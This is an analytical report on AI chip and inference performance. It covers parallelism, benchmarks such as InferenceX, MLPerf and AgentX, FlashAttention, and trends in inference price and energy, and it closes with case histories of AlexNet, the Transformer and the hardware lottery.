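At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 billion bytes, more than twice what a GB200 can hold. Engineers have several ways to divide such a model, and they often combine them:

- **Tensor parallelism** gives every chip a piece of each matrix. The chips work on the same token together, but they have to exchange partial results in every layer.
- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each chip different layers. The chips exchange much less data, but a single token still has to pass through them one after another.
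- **Expert parallelism** puts different experts on different chips. Each token travels to the chips that hold its experts, and the results travel back.
- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and different text to process. In training, the groups also have to combine their corrections to the weights.

Bigger groups of chips use memory more efficiently. If each chip has ten requests, 80 requests share each reading of the weights in a group of eight chips, and 720 share it in a group of 72. Each chip in the larger group also reads only a ninth as many weights. The gain depends on links between the chips that are fast enough to carry the extra traffic.

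Nvidia's rack-scale machines use NVLink to connect 72 GPUs to a set of switches, so any chip can reach any other through a single switch. This suits expert parallelism, in which tokens can go to any chip in the group. Google connects most of its TPUs in a torus, a grid whose opposite edges are joined. In the three-dimensional version, each chip has direct links to six neighbours. Google can extend this pattern to thousands of chips, whereas traffic between Nvidia's racks usually goes over a slower network.

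The disadvantage of a torus is that data for a distant chip has to pass through the chips in between. In a torus of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, the farthest chip is six links away and the average distance is three. With 16 × 16 × 16 chips, the farthest is 24 links away and the average is 12. A torus works well when chips add up partial results by passing them from neighbour to neighbour, which is common in training. It works less well for scattering tokens among many experts.

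Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites modelling by Epoch AI in which a GB300 in a group of 72 chips has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, even though both use the same generation of silicon. The benefit of the larger group shrinks when a provider serves a few users very quickly, because those jobs stay within eight chips anyway, according to a summary of test results on the forum SemiWiki.

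### Peak and sustained speed

Epoch AI checked its model against 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, the previous version, on Nvidia chips. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These losses cut the predicted output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. The 30% figure also includes time spent moving results between chips, which the model doesn't treat separately, so the memory itself may reach a higher share of its peak bandwidth.

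Fixed delays matter most when a machine serves only one user. With GLM-5, a large open model, at 4-bit precision, eight B200s have to read about 21 billion bytes to generate each token. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, they could generate about 3,000 tokens per second. In SemiAnalysis' tests with short prompts, the fastest conventional setup reached 256 tokens per second.

Most of that gap comes from the way GPUs run programs. A conventional serving program starts thousands of kernels one after another, and each must be set up, synchronised with the others and shut down. Each also writes its intermediate results to memory for the next one to read. Memory bandwidth has grown two- to threefold with each generation of chips, but the delay before the first byte arrives has not improved.

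A program called TileRT avoids much of this by compiling the whole model into one kernel that keeps running. On eight B200s, it generated 494 tokens per second for a single user at 8-bit precision, compared with 136 for the best conventional 8-bit setup. That is at most a third of the speed the memory bandwidth would allow. TileRT handles only one request at a time on each server. It supports only a few models because engineers have to plan the kernel in detail for each new model design.

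A provider may accept very low utilisation to give users quick answers. In one of SemiAnalysis' tests, a GB300 system running GLM-5 handled 12 requests at once and processed about 240 tokens per second per chip, counting both prompts and answers. GLM-5 uses roughly 42 billion weights per token, so each chip performed about 20 trillion operations per second. That is 0.13% of the chip's 4-bit peak, whereas large training runs typically reach 30–50% of peak.

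### InferenceX

SemiAnalysis launched the InferenceX benchmark in October 2025 under the name InferenceMAX. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes how it runs open models every night on hundreds of chips with the latest open-source serving software. Each test fixes the model, the number format and the approximate lengths of prompts and answers, then varies the number of simultaneous requests. The results form a curve of tokens per second per chip against tokens per second per user.

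The curve of output per chip against speed per user is much more informative than any single point on it. In one example from SemiAnalysis, raising the speed for each user about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut the output of each chip to about a thirtieth, from 5,900 tokens per second to 200.

The comparison first included Google's TPUs in September 2026, when SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) presented the first third-party results for Ironwood, the seventh generation. In a test with Qwen3.5 397B at 8-bit precision and 20 tokens per second per user, each Ironwood chip processed 9,364 tokens per second, compared with 8,903 for the B200 and 8,925 for the B300, according to 卜 in *SemiAnalysis：谷歌TPU杀入英伟达腹地，Ironwood每美元性能最高领先B200 50%*.

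At that point on the curve, Ironwood also produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200. Only 5% came from speed, and the rest came from the lower hourly cost that SemiAnalysis assumed for the chip. Nvidia's chips were ahead at 4-bit precision, which Ironwood doesn't support directly. A GB300 rack was also about 30% better per dollar at moderate response times when it used separate chips for prompts and for text generation, which Ironwood's software could not yet do. Google has since released several eighth-generation TPUs (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*), so these results no longer describe its best hardware.

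Fixed-length tests are a poor measure of how well a system runs AI agents, which work through many steps and keep adding to a long conversation. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis therefore introduced AgentX, which replays recorded sessions from two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The median input is 140,000 tokens, of which the system could take up to 99.2% from stored context, leaving only about 1,100 tokens to process. Performance depends heavily on whether the system sends each request to a chip that already holds its context, and on how fast it can fetch context from elsewhere.

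Amazon's Trainium3 led Nvidia's GB300 by 4% in an AgentX comparison using 4-bit versions of GLM, but the GB300 began answering sooner, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026). A buyer whose users wait for replies might still prefer the GB300.

### MLPerf

MLPerf is a family of tests run by MLCommons, an industry consortium. Companies submit their own results under common rules. MLPerf Training measures the time a system takes to train a model to a target accuracy, so faster arithmetic improves the result only if the model reaches that accuracy sooner.

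In the November 2026 MLPerf Training round, Nvidia was the only company with results on every test. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a gain of up to twofold for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation. Google entered ten results, some on its own Ironwood TPUs and some on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. In one, 640 Ironwood TPUs trained a coding agent to the target accuracy in 18.02 minutes, according to *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (格隆汇, 2026).

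For running models, Vera Rubin's measured advantage over the GB300 varies widely. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that Vera Rubin was 95% faster in the September round of MLPerf Inference. Two months later, NVIDIA (2026) announced a more than tenfold advantage per kilowatt in MLPerf Endpoints, a new test based on coding agents and office workflows. That comparison requires the systems to deliver an average of at least 50 tokens per second per user. The last two rows of the table are calculated from NVIDIA's provisional results.

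| | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 48 | 32 |
| Requests at once | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second per user | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| Total tokens per second | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Power, kilowatts | 60 | 100.9 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 37 | 410 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 46 | 1,294 |

Vera Rubin's gain over the GB300 is 11-fold per kilowatt and 28-fold per chip. Both figures depend on the speed the benchmark required, so they aren't general measures of how much better the new chip is. At that speed, Vera Rubin handled 32 requests per chip at a time, while the GB300 handled only one and so lost nearly all the benefit of batching. A slower target would probably have narrowed the gap, because the GB300 could then have used larger batches.

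Very large batches raise throughput but delay the first token. In the Endpoints results that Nexithon Technologies describes, Vera Rubin's highest throughput was 48,929 tokens per second, with 1,536 requests at once. A tenth of those requests waited more than nine seconds for their first token. With five requests at once, throughput was only 804 tokens per second, but nine out of ten requests got their first token within 0.2 seconds. Nexithon Technologies therefore recommends comparing machines by goodput, the number of requests per second that meet every response-time target.

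### New hardware and new software

A clean comparison of hardware and software gains would run the same software on old and new chips, then old and new software on the same chip. The second test is easy, but the first is nearly impossible at high performance because engineers rewrite important kernels for each chip generation. The gains credited to new hardware therefore include some gains from software.

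| What changed | Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Nvidia chips, MLPerf Inference v6.0 to v6.1 | Up to 1.6× |
| Software | GB200 over four months, quick-response work | Up to 5× |
| Storage and software | Eight B300s, with and without shared storage for context | 3.7× |
| Links between chips | Blackwell Ultra chips in groups of 72 or 8 (modelled) | 1.9× |
| Chip generation, with its software | GB300 to Vera Rubin, MLPerf Inference v6.1 | 1.95× |
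| Chip generation, with its software | GB300 to Vera Rubin, MLPerf Endpoints | 11× per kilowatt |

Software improvements between two rounds of the same test thus gave gains of up to 1.6-fold, not far short of the 1.95-fold gain from a new generation of chips. The fivefold gain on the GB200, which IT-Online attributes to Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM serving software, is larger than that generational gain. But "up to" figures are best cases, and part of such a gain comes from software catching up with a new chip, since it is rarely ready at launch. A comparison of the H100 with a well-tuned GB200 already includes that part, so adding it separately would be the kind of double counting that Byrnes describes.

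The storage result comes from a test by WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius, which replayed coding-agent sessions for eight hours, with 512 active at a time. Without shared storage, the server ran out of room for old context, and 60% of its prompt processing repeated earlier work. Shared storage raised the share of requests that got a first token within five seconds from 44% to 97%. WEKA sells storage, so it has an interest in this result, but the test shows how a machine can be fully occupied with computation that better system design would avoid.

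### FlashAttention

FlashAttention is an example of software that speeds up a chip by reducing memory traffic. In the attention step, each token receives a weighted average of information from other tokens. A simple program for this step calculates a score for every pair of tokens, writes the full table of scores to memory and reads it back to convert the scores into weightings. It then writes the weightings to memory and reads them back to compute the averages.

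For 8,192 tokens, the table has 67 million entries and takes up 134 million bytes in a 16-bit format. Writing it twice and reading it twice moves 537 million bytes. The step's inputs and outputs take up only about 8 million bytes if each token has 128 numbers. A model repeats this step many times in every layer.

FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough to stay in the chip's fast internal memory, and never writes out the full table. This works because a weighted average needs only two running totals. Suppose the first block contains the values 10 and 20, with weights of 1 and 3. The weighted sum is 70 and the weights add up to 4. The next block contains 30 and 40, with weights of 4 and 2, which brings the totals to 270 and 10. The average is 27, the same as if the program had processed all four values together. The real program also rescales its totals as it goes, to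 keep the numbers within range.

FlashAttention gives the same result as standard attention apart from rounding, so the model learns nothing more from each operation. That fits the negligible compute-equivalent gain that Sanderson and colleagues measured. FlashAttention also makes long texts practical, because it doesn't store the full table of attention scores as a simple program does. The memory needed for that table grows with the square of the text's length.

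### Kernels written by AI

Work of this kind takes scarce experts a long time, so AI systems that could do it would make every existing chip more productive. In November 2026 the company doubleAI used its code-optimisation system, Maxwell, to speed up DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on B200s. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. With more than a hundred sessions running at once, each user got answers twice as fast. The B200s also outperformed every comparable published setup on GB300s, which have a much higher peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic.

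This is the company's own comparison, and it covers the complete serving system, so the threefold gain can't be credited to kernels alone. vLLM also has to support many models and chips, while Maxwell optimised for one combination. AI may be most useful for this kind of specific optimisation, since few companies can afford a team of specialists for every combination.

SemiAnalysis was more cautious in August, finding that coding agents speed up tuning within known templates but that new kinds of optimisation still require expert judgement. Programs like TileRT are especially hard for agents to optimise because they run everything in one kernel, which makes it harder to measure which part is slow.

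### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI introduced its index of memory, links and arithmetic in November 2026. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents the index as a replacement for comparisons based on operations per second. Its unit is the capacity of one GB300. For AI agents, a GB300 has roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100, although its peak 8-bit speed is 2.5 times as high.

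The 25-fold gain comes from several smaller improvements that reinforce one another, since no single specification improved that much. For example, when running Kimi K2.6, each GB300 can hold 16 times as much context as an H100, even though it has only 3.6 times as much memory. Eight H100s have 640 billion bytes of memory, and the model would take up 500 billion of them, which leaves 17.5 billion per chip for context. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 trillion bytes and needs only one copy of the model, which leaves about 280 billion per chip. This calculation is separate from Epoch AI's index, and an operator could narrow the gap by spreading the model over more H100s, although data would then have to travel over slower links between servers.

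In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and calculated that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power. Earlier work by Epoch AI suggests caution in projecting that difference forward. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total computing power was growing 3.4-fold a year and total memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. Its model predicted that inference capacity would also grow about 3.4-fold a year, for both short and long prompts. The model assumed all the chips were already in 72-chip racks, so it could not show any gain from replacing smaller groups with larger ones. Moving from groups of eight to groups of 72 may have produced a large one-time gain.

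The index also depends on the workload it models. In the May estimate, lengthening prompts 16-fold, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, cut the estimated output of the world's GB200s and GB300s 40-fold, from 20 billion tokens per second to 500 million.

### What benchmarks leave out

Benchmark results often depend on how much work engineers have put into a machine. AgentPerf, a test by the research firm Artificial Analysis, measures how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. The GB300 rack served 91,507 agents per megawatt, compared with 3,551 for a server with eight of AMD's MI355X chips, according to Forkast News. But Artificial Analysis set up the AMD server itself, without a submission from AMD. In the September round of MLPerf Inference, AMD's chips outperformed the GB200 on an older Llama model. The 26-fold gap in AgentPerf therefore reflects differences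 in the chips, the number of chips linked together and the tuning.

Companies can also tune their systems too much for the test. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* says that companies often submit software written specially for a benchmark, which real customers would not use. The organisers of InferenceX try to avoid this by asking chip makers for settings close to those in their public guides. Even so, Nvidia's first entry included a warm-up phase that AMD hadn't realised was allowed. The organisers removed the warm-up, lengthened the test and accepted blame for the unclear rules.

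The largest AI developers also run private models on private software. InferenceX used DeepSeek's model as a stand-in for OpenAI's because Chen and colleagues thought the two models had similar designs, but outsiders can't check this. Google's engineers have long used their own software on TPUs, while outside developers had to translate programs written in PyTorch, the most common AI framework. Public tests may therefore understate how well TPUs perform for Google but still be a fair guide for a new customer.

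The original InferenceX tests used random prompts so that no machine could save work by reusing stored context. This made the chips easier to compare but left out most of what matters for agents. Even tests that replay agent sessions can miss time spent outside the accelerator. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) describes a university benchmark that separately records the time spent waiting for tools, such as programs run at the model's request. Those tools run on ordinary processors, so a faster accelerator does not shorten the wait.

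## Price and energy records for running models

Companies that run AI models for customers publish their prices, which depend on the chips, the serving software, the efficiency of the model and the seller's profit. For a fixed level of performance, the price of a task has three parts:

**Price per task = operations per task × cost per operation × markup**

The price of a task is the number of operations it takes, multiplied by the cost per operation and by the markup, which is the ratio of the price to the provider's cost. Better algorithms and data reduce the operations per task, by letting a smaller model do the work of a larger one or by reaching the answer in fewer tokens. Better hardware and system design reduce the cost per operation, and competition reduces the markup. The yearly rates of change multiply too. If operations per task fall by a factor of 3 in a year, the cost per operation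 falls by a factor of 1.4 and the markup stays the same, the price falls by a factor of 4.2.

### The price of a benchmark score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, taken from Epoch AI's records, by the lowest price per token that any provider charged, taken from archived Artificial Analysis pages. The prices cover April 2024 to November 2025. The largest sample has 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The others cover competition mathematics (AIME) and software repair (SWE-bench Verified), for which there are only 21 prices.

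Token prices alone can be misleading because models differ in how many tokens they need. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Reaching a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold, which implies that each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much.

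Gundlach and colleagues fitted this equation separately for each benchmark:

**log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t**

Here *t* is time in years, and logit(score) is the logarithm of score / (1 − score). The logit makes a rise from 90% to 95% count for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. The coefficient *β₂* is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price among models with the same score. A value of −1.67, for example, means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

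The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Their prices fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on AIME (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified they fell 4.7-fold, but the interval is 0.7 to 32, so the data don't rule out rising prices.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the performance level. That estimate used prices per token, with data starting in 2023, and covered far fewer models. In 2026 Epoch AI conceded that the older figures were not ideal evidence, partly because they ignored reasoning models, and put the trend at very roughly a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

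### Separating profits, chips and algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues repeated the calculation with only open-weight models to remove the effect of changing profit margins. Anyone with enough chips can download such a model and sell access to it, so competition should keep prices close to costs. They then adjusted for cheaper hardware, using Rahman's 2024 estimate that chip performance per dollar rises 30% a year, and attributed what remained to algorithms. As in the training studies, "algorithms" includes better data and distillation.

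The table follows these steps. The competition factors and the logarithmic shares are calculated from the published rates.

| | GPQA-Diamond | AIME | Share of logarithmic fall, GPQA-Diamond | Share of logarithmic fall, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly price fall, all models | 5.3× | 11.7× | 100% | 100% |
| Yearly price fall, open-weight models | 4.6× | 4.7× | – | – |
| Competition (first row divided by second) | 1.15× | 2.5× | 9% | 37% |
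| Hardware | 1.43× | 1.43× | 21% | 15% |
| Algorithms (what remains) | 3.2× | 3.3× | 70% | 48% |

The competition factor is the least convincing. A model's price per token is the same for science and mathematics questions, so shrinking margins should have lowered the cost of answering both by similar amounts. The gap on AIME could mean that closed models improved faster at mathematics. The intervals for open models and for all models also overlap widely.

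Other evidence suggests that competition affects prices, though. Among models scoring 40–60% on GPQA-Diamond, the lowest price dropped suddenly, with no matching drop among open models. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, an earlier analysis using a different benchmark, describes a similar break around May 2024 and suggests that cheap open models pushed down the prices of later proprietary ones.

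This pressure seems to work mainly through new releases, which offer more capability for the money. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that the list price of a given model version changes in only 3.5% of weeks. When the price of an important version changes, it goes up as often as down.

### How reliable the threefold estimate is

Open-weight prices still include profits and subsidies. A constant markup wouldn't affect the estimated algorithmic gain, because it would raise the first and last prices by the same proportion, but a changing markup would. If providers of open models charged 50% above cost at the start of the period and 10% above cost at the end, the shrinking markup would account for a factor of about 1.2 a year, reducing the estimated gain on GPQA-Diamond from 3.2 to 2.6. Gundlach and colleagues excluded prices of zero as promotional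 offers, but other below-cost prices would remain in the data. They also excluded price increases that occurred when cheap providers stopped offering an old model.

Shortages could instead make the estimate too low. Epoch AI expects scarce computing capacity to raise the price of the most capable models. A price-based method would then show slower algorithmic progress even if the models were improving as fast as before.

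Gundlach and colleagues make a small error in their hardware adjustment. They treat a 30% rise in performance per dollar as a 30% fall in the cost of a fixed amount of computation, but the cost falls by only 23%. Correcting this raises the algorithmic gain to about 3.5 on GPQA-Diamond and 3.6 on AIME. Using Epoch AI's newer figure of 49% a year instead lowers both to about 3.1, so the estimates depend little on the exact trend in peak performance.

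A bigger problem is that peak performance leaves out much of what makes a machine cheaper to run. Faster memory, better links between chips and better serving software all reduce the price of a task, but this method counts those savings as algorithmic progress. Serving software alone has sometimes made existing chips several times faster within months.

The threefold estimate depends on hardware having improved no faster than its peak speed, and a rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of growth in capacity to run AI agents, each unit of computing power became about 1.8 times as useful in a year. Combined with the 49% trend, a dollar of hardware would do about 2.6 times as much of this work each year. Dividing the fall in open-model prices by 2.6 leaves a factor of only about 1.8 for algorithms and serving software. This result is probably too low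 for ordinary benchmark questions, because the capacity figure is for a later year and for agents with very long prompts.

The choice of models matters even more. With all open models included, prices on GPQA-Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year. This is less than the hardware adjustment, which would mean that algorithms got worse. Gundlach and colleagues think many developers were pursuing other goals, such as quick responses. That is plausible, but restricting the sample to models that improved on earlier ones also favours a steep trend, because it removes later models that brought no improvement. The threefold figure is therefore a better guide to the price trend for a buyer who looks for the cheapest adequate model than to the trend for the average model.

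The rate of decline also varies widely with the level of performance. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest GPQA-Diamond band but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. After the same hardware adjustment, the gain in the lowest band is only about 1.2-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs lowered costs more for capable models. Timing may also contribute, since the record for a high band starts when only new and expensive models can reach it.

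The fastest price declines may also overstate what users gain. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in other work. A small model can match a large one's score on a science benchmark and still be unable to replace it as an agent.

### Energy per answer

Unlike prices, energy measurements don't include profit margins. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 small models, which use at most 20 billion weights per token, on eight kinds of accelerator. The roughly one million queries came mostly from real ChatGPT chats and a collection of reasoning problems. For each model and accelerator pair, they divided the share of queries the model answered successfully by the accelerator's average power in watts. A chat answer counted as successful if another AI model judged it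 at least as good as a much larger model's answer.

For each year from 2023 to 2025, the study paired a leading small model with a leading accelerator for local use. The power column is the success rate divided by the published success per watt.

| Year | Model | Accelerator | Success rate | Success per watt (2023 = 1) | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 1.0 | 293 W |
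| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 2.3 | 271 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 5.3 | 171 W |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware. These factors are, respectively, the rise in success rate and the fall in power shown in the table.

The 3.1-fold gain reflects the newer model answering more queries, including harder ones that the older model couldn't answer, rather than the same work taking a third of the energy. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so this factor could grow at most another 1.4-fold. Gundlach and colleagues cite the 3.1 as similar to their own estimate for algorithms, but the agreement is a coincidence, because their estimate is a yearly fall in cost at fixed performance and the 3.1 is a two-year rise in performance.

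Success per watt also does not reflect how long an answer takes. With the same small model at 4-bit precision, an iPhone 16 Pro achieved seven times as much success per watt as the M4 Max, but it took 37 seconds per query instead of 3.5. It achieved only twice as much success per joule, which is based on the total energy used.

By that better measure, Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an 18-fold gain over 16 months, with a factor of about 3 from models and 5.9 from hardware. Hardware becomes the larger contributor because newer accelerators finish each query sooner. If the model factor is again a ratio of success rates, the hardware factor may also include savings from newer models that use fewer weights or tokens per answer.

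Nvidia's B200 achieved 1.6 to 2.3 times as much success per joule as the M4 Max when both ran the same models, which is a cleaner comparison of hardware. Both machines handled one query at a time, which is normal for a personal computer but wasteful for a data-centre chip. When the B200 batched 64 queries together, its success per joule rose 11- to 20-fold. With one of the smaller models, the energy per query fell from 6,449 joules to 548, even though the chip drew about 3.5 times as much power. Batching therefore saved more energy than all the hardware improvements in the 16-month comparison.

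Shortening number formats from 16 bits to 4 also reduced energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5, but each halving lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. As with training, it is debatable whether this counts as a hardware or an algorithmic gain.

### Cheaper tasks and larger bills

The cost of a fixed task can fall while total spending rises, because customers run more tasks and choose harder ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Newer leading models were often larger and produced much more text before answering. If the price of computation falls tenfold but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much computation, the total cost rises tenfold.

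About half of the progress on GPQA-Diamond coincided with higher spending. Among the best-value models, scores improved by 1.30 units a year on the logit scale, but by only 0.68 with the cost of the test held constant. Higher spending mattered less on AIME, where holding cost constant lowered the rate from 2.6 to 2.2.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the high cost of running models will last, because reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers. The provider has to pay for those answers every time someone uses the model, whereas training costs can be spread over all users. Epoch AI accepts much of this for new capabilities but replies that the cost of each one falls over time. At the fastest rate it considers plausible, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. The two positions are compatible,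 since a developer that always wants the best model keeps paying the high initial price, while a customer with a fixed need can wait for the price to fall.

So far, buyers seem to have taken most of the gain as better models rather than lower bills. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that the average price paid, weighted by tokens, falls only 17% a year. Use has also grown greatly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending covers training as well as running models.

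### Running costs and training efficiency

The threefold yearly gain in running models is close to the 2.7-fold gain from the statistical fit to training records, but the first concerns the operations needed to answer a question and the second those needed to train the model. Under the Chinchilla rule, the number of weights grows with the square root of training compute, so a 2.7-fold saving in training compute would make the model about 1.6 times smaller and reduce the operations needed to generate each token by the same factor.

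Developers can also trade training efficiency against running efficiency. A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights and 2 trillion training tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If a model with 25 billion weights could match it after training on 12 trillion tokens, it would take 1.5 times as many operations to train but a quarter as many to generate each token. Training efficiency would appear to have fallen and running efficiency to have risen, without any new invention. Reasoning can do the reverse, by getting better answers from the same model with more computation per answer. Multiplying the rates of improvement in training and running efficiency would count some gains twice, because a better training method often also makes the finished model smaller.

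Running efficiency is the more important of the two for some questions, such as whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. Tadepalli models this question. Running efficiency matters here because it determines how much research those chips can do. In the model, progress keeps speeding up only if running efficiency grows faster than research inputs have grown in the past, which is about 2.4-fold a year. The estimate of 3.2 from open-model prices is above that threshold, but the rough figure of 1.8, which allows for better memory and links, is below it. Progress keeps speeding up in none of Tadepalli's simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

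## Case histories of chips and the models built on them

Assigning percentages of AI progress to hardware and algorithms assumes that each would have made its contribution without the other. The history of a single model can test this assumption, because engineers often record which design choices depended on which chip.

### AlexNet on two gaming cards

AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, combined an old kind of neural network with new hardware. According to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), researchers had designed deep convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters to every part of an image, by 1982. By 1989 they were training them with backpropagation, the method still used today. But networks with many layers were impractical on ordinary processors, which work through instructions one after another and exchange data with memory through a single channel. GPUs,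 which chip makers had developed for graphics, do many simple operations at once.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network had 60 million weights, and they trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs for five to six days, using two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards that cost $500 each. For 81% of test images, the right category out of 1,000 was among the network's top five guesses.

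Running AlexNet on one image takes about 1.43 billion operations, and training on it takes about three times as many. Ninety passes through the training photographs therefore took roughly 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 31% of what the two graphics cards could have done at peak speed in five and a half days. A processor that sustained 10 billion operations per second would have needed about a year and a half for the same work.

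But Hernandez and Brown found that, by 2019, better methods could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute. With those methods, the same hypothetical processor would have finished in 12 days. Better algorithms could therefore have made up for the lack of GPUs in 2012, although researchers found those algorithms largely by experimenting on GPUs.

Besides old ideas and fast chips, AlexNet also depended on a simpler activation function, which let a network reach the same training error six times faster than the usual one did in a test on smaller images. It needed a large set of photographs too, because the network tended to memorise its examples even with 1.2 million of them. The hardware also shaped the design, since the network was too big for one card's 3 billion bytes of memory and Krizhevsky and colleagues had to split it across two.

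### The Transformer and parallel training

An LSTM, the Transformer's predecessor, updates its running memory after every token, and each update needs the result of the previous one. To train on a passage of 1,000 tokens, a chip must go through 1,000 steps in order. A Transformer has no running memory, and the whole passage is available during training, so the chip can put all 1,000 tokens through the same matrix multiplications and block each token from using later ones.

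An H100 needs about 300 tokens at a time to keep its arithmetic units busy. A Transformer can take them all from a single passage, whereas an LSTM takes one token from each passage and so needs about 300 passages at once. Engineers can batch that many, but the LSTM still has to finish each token in a passage before starting the next, and larger batches eventually stop speeding up learning.

The Transformer therefore raised both hardware utilisation and algorithmic efficiency. A developer in 2017 would have noticed both gains, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only the gain in algorithmic efficiency, because they counted operations rather than hours.

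Transformers suit parallel chips mostly during training and when reading prompts. When a Transformer writes an answer, each new token depends on the previous one, just as in an LSTM. It also has to store context for every earlier token, while an LSTM's memory stays the same size. If chips had had little memory and users had mainly wanted long answers, LSTMs would have had a better chance.

### Hooker and Sutton on why ideas win

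Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost out for decades because the available hardware and software did not suit them. Engineers built parallel computers such as the Connection Machine in the 1980s, but they designed most of them for programs that followed logical rules, the dominant approach to AI at the time.

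Hooker's modern example of a design that lost out because of hardware is the capsule network, which was meant to cope better with rotated objects and with how parts make up a whole. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which are built around matrix multiplication. Hooker reports that a new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and that it pays off only if it stays in use for more than three years. Chip designers therefore aim at models that are already popular, which can entrench the disadvantage of models that run poorly on existing chips.

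Sutton (2019) emphasizes the quantity of computation in *The Bitter Lesson*, arguing from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers who build in their own understanding of a problem make quick gains, but they plan as if computing power were fixed, and simpler methods that use more of it overtake theirs. For example, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game.

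AlexNet fits both accounts, and so does chess, since Sutton notes that the winning program used special hardware. The accounts differ mainly in that Sutton treats computation as one thing that gets cheaper, while Hooker expects it to get cheaper much faster for some ideas than for others. Nvidia's record supports Hooker here. By Dally's count, its chips became 4,800 times faster at AI arithmetic between 2012 and 2024, but smaller transistors, the improvement most likely to also help other kinds of program, contributed only a factor of 3.

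Hooker concedes that the argument is hard to test, because nobody knows how a failed idea would have done on different chips. Capsule networks might have failed anyway. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also direct the design of hardware, partly by creating a market for it. Google's TPU and Nvidia's matrix instructions both came after neural networks had succeeded on graphics chips.

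Hooker also doubted in 2020 that ever-larger networks would keep bringing worthwhile gains, noting that nearly doubling the size of one image classifier had raised its accuracy by less than two percentage points. Larger language models have since improved enormously, which weakens the case against scaling but doesn't show whether another combination of chip and algorithm would have done better. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that Transformers may be crowding out one possible alternative, text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several rounds. The example is debatable, because refining many tokens at once suits parallel chips quite well.

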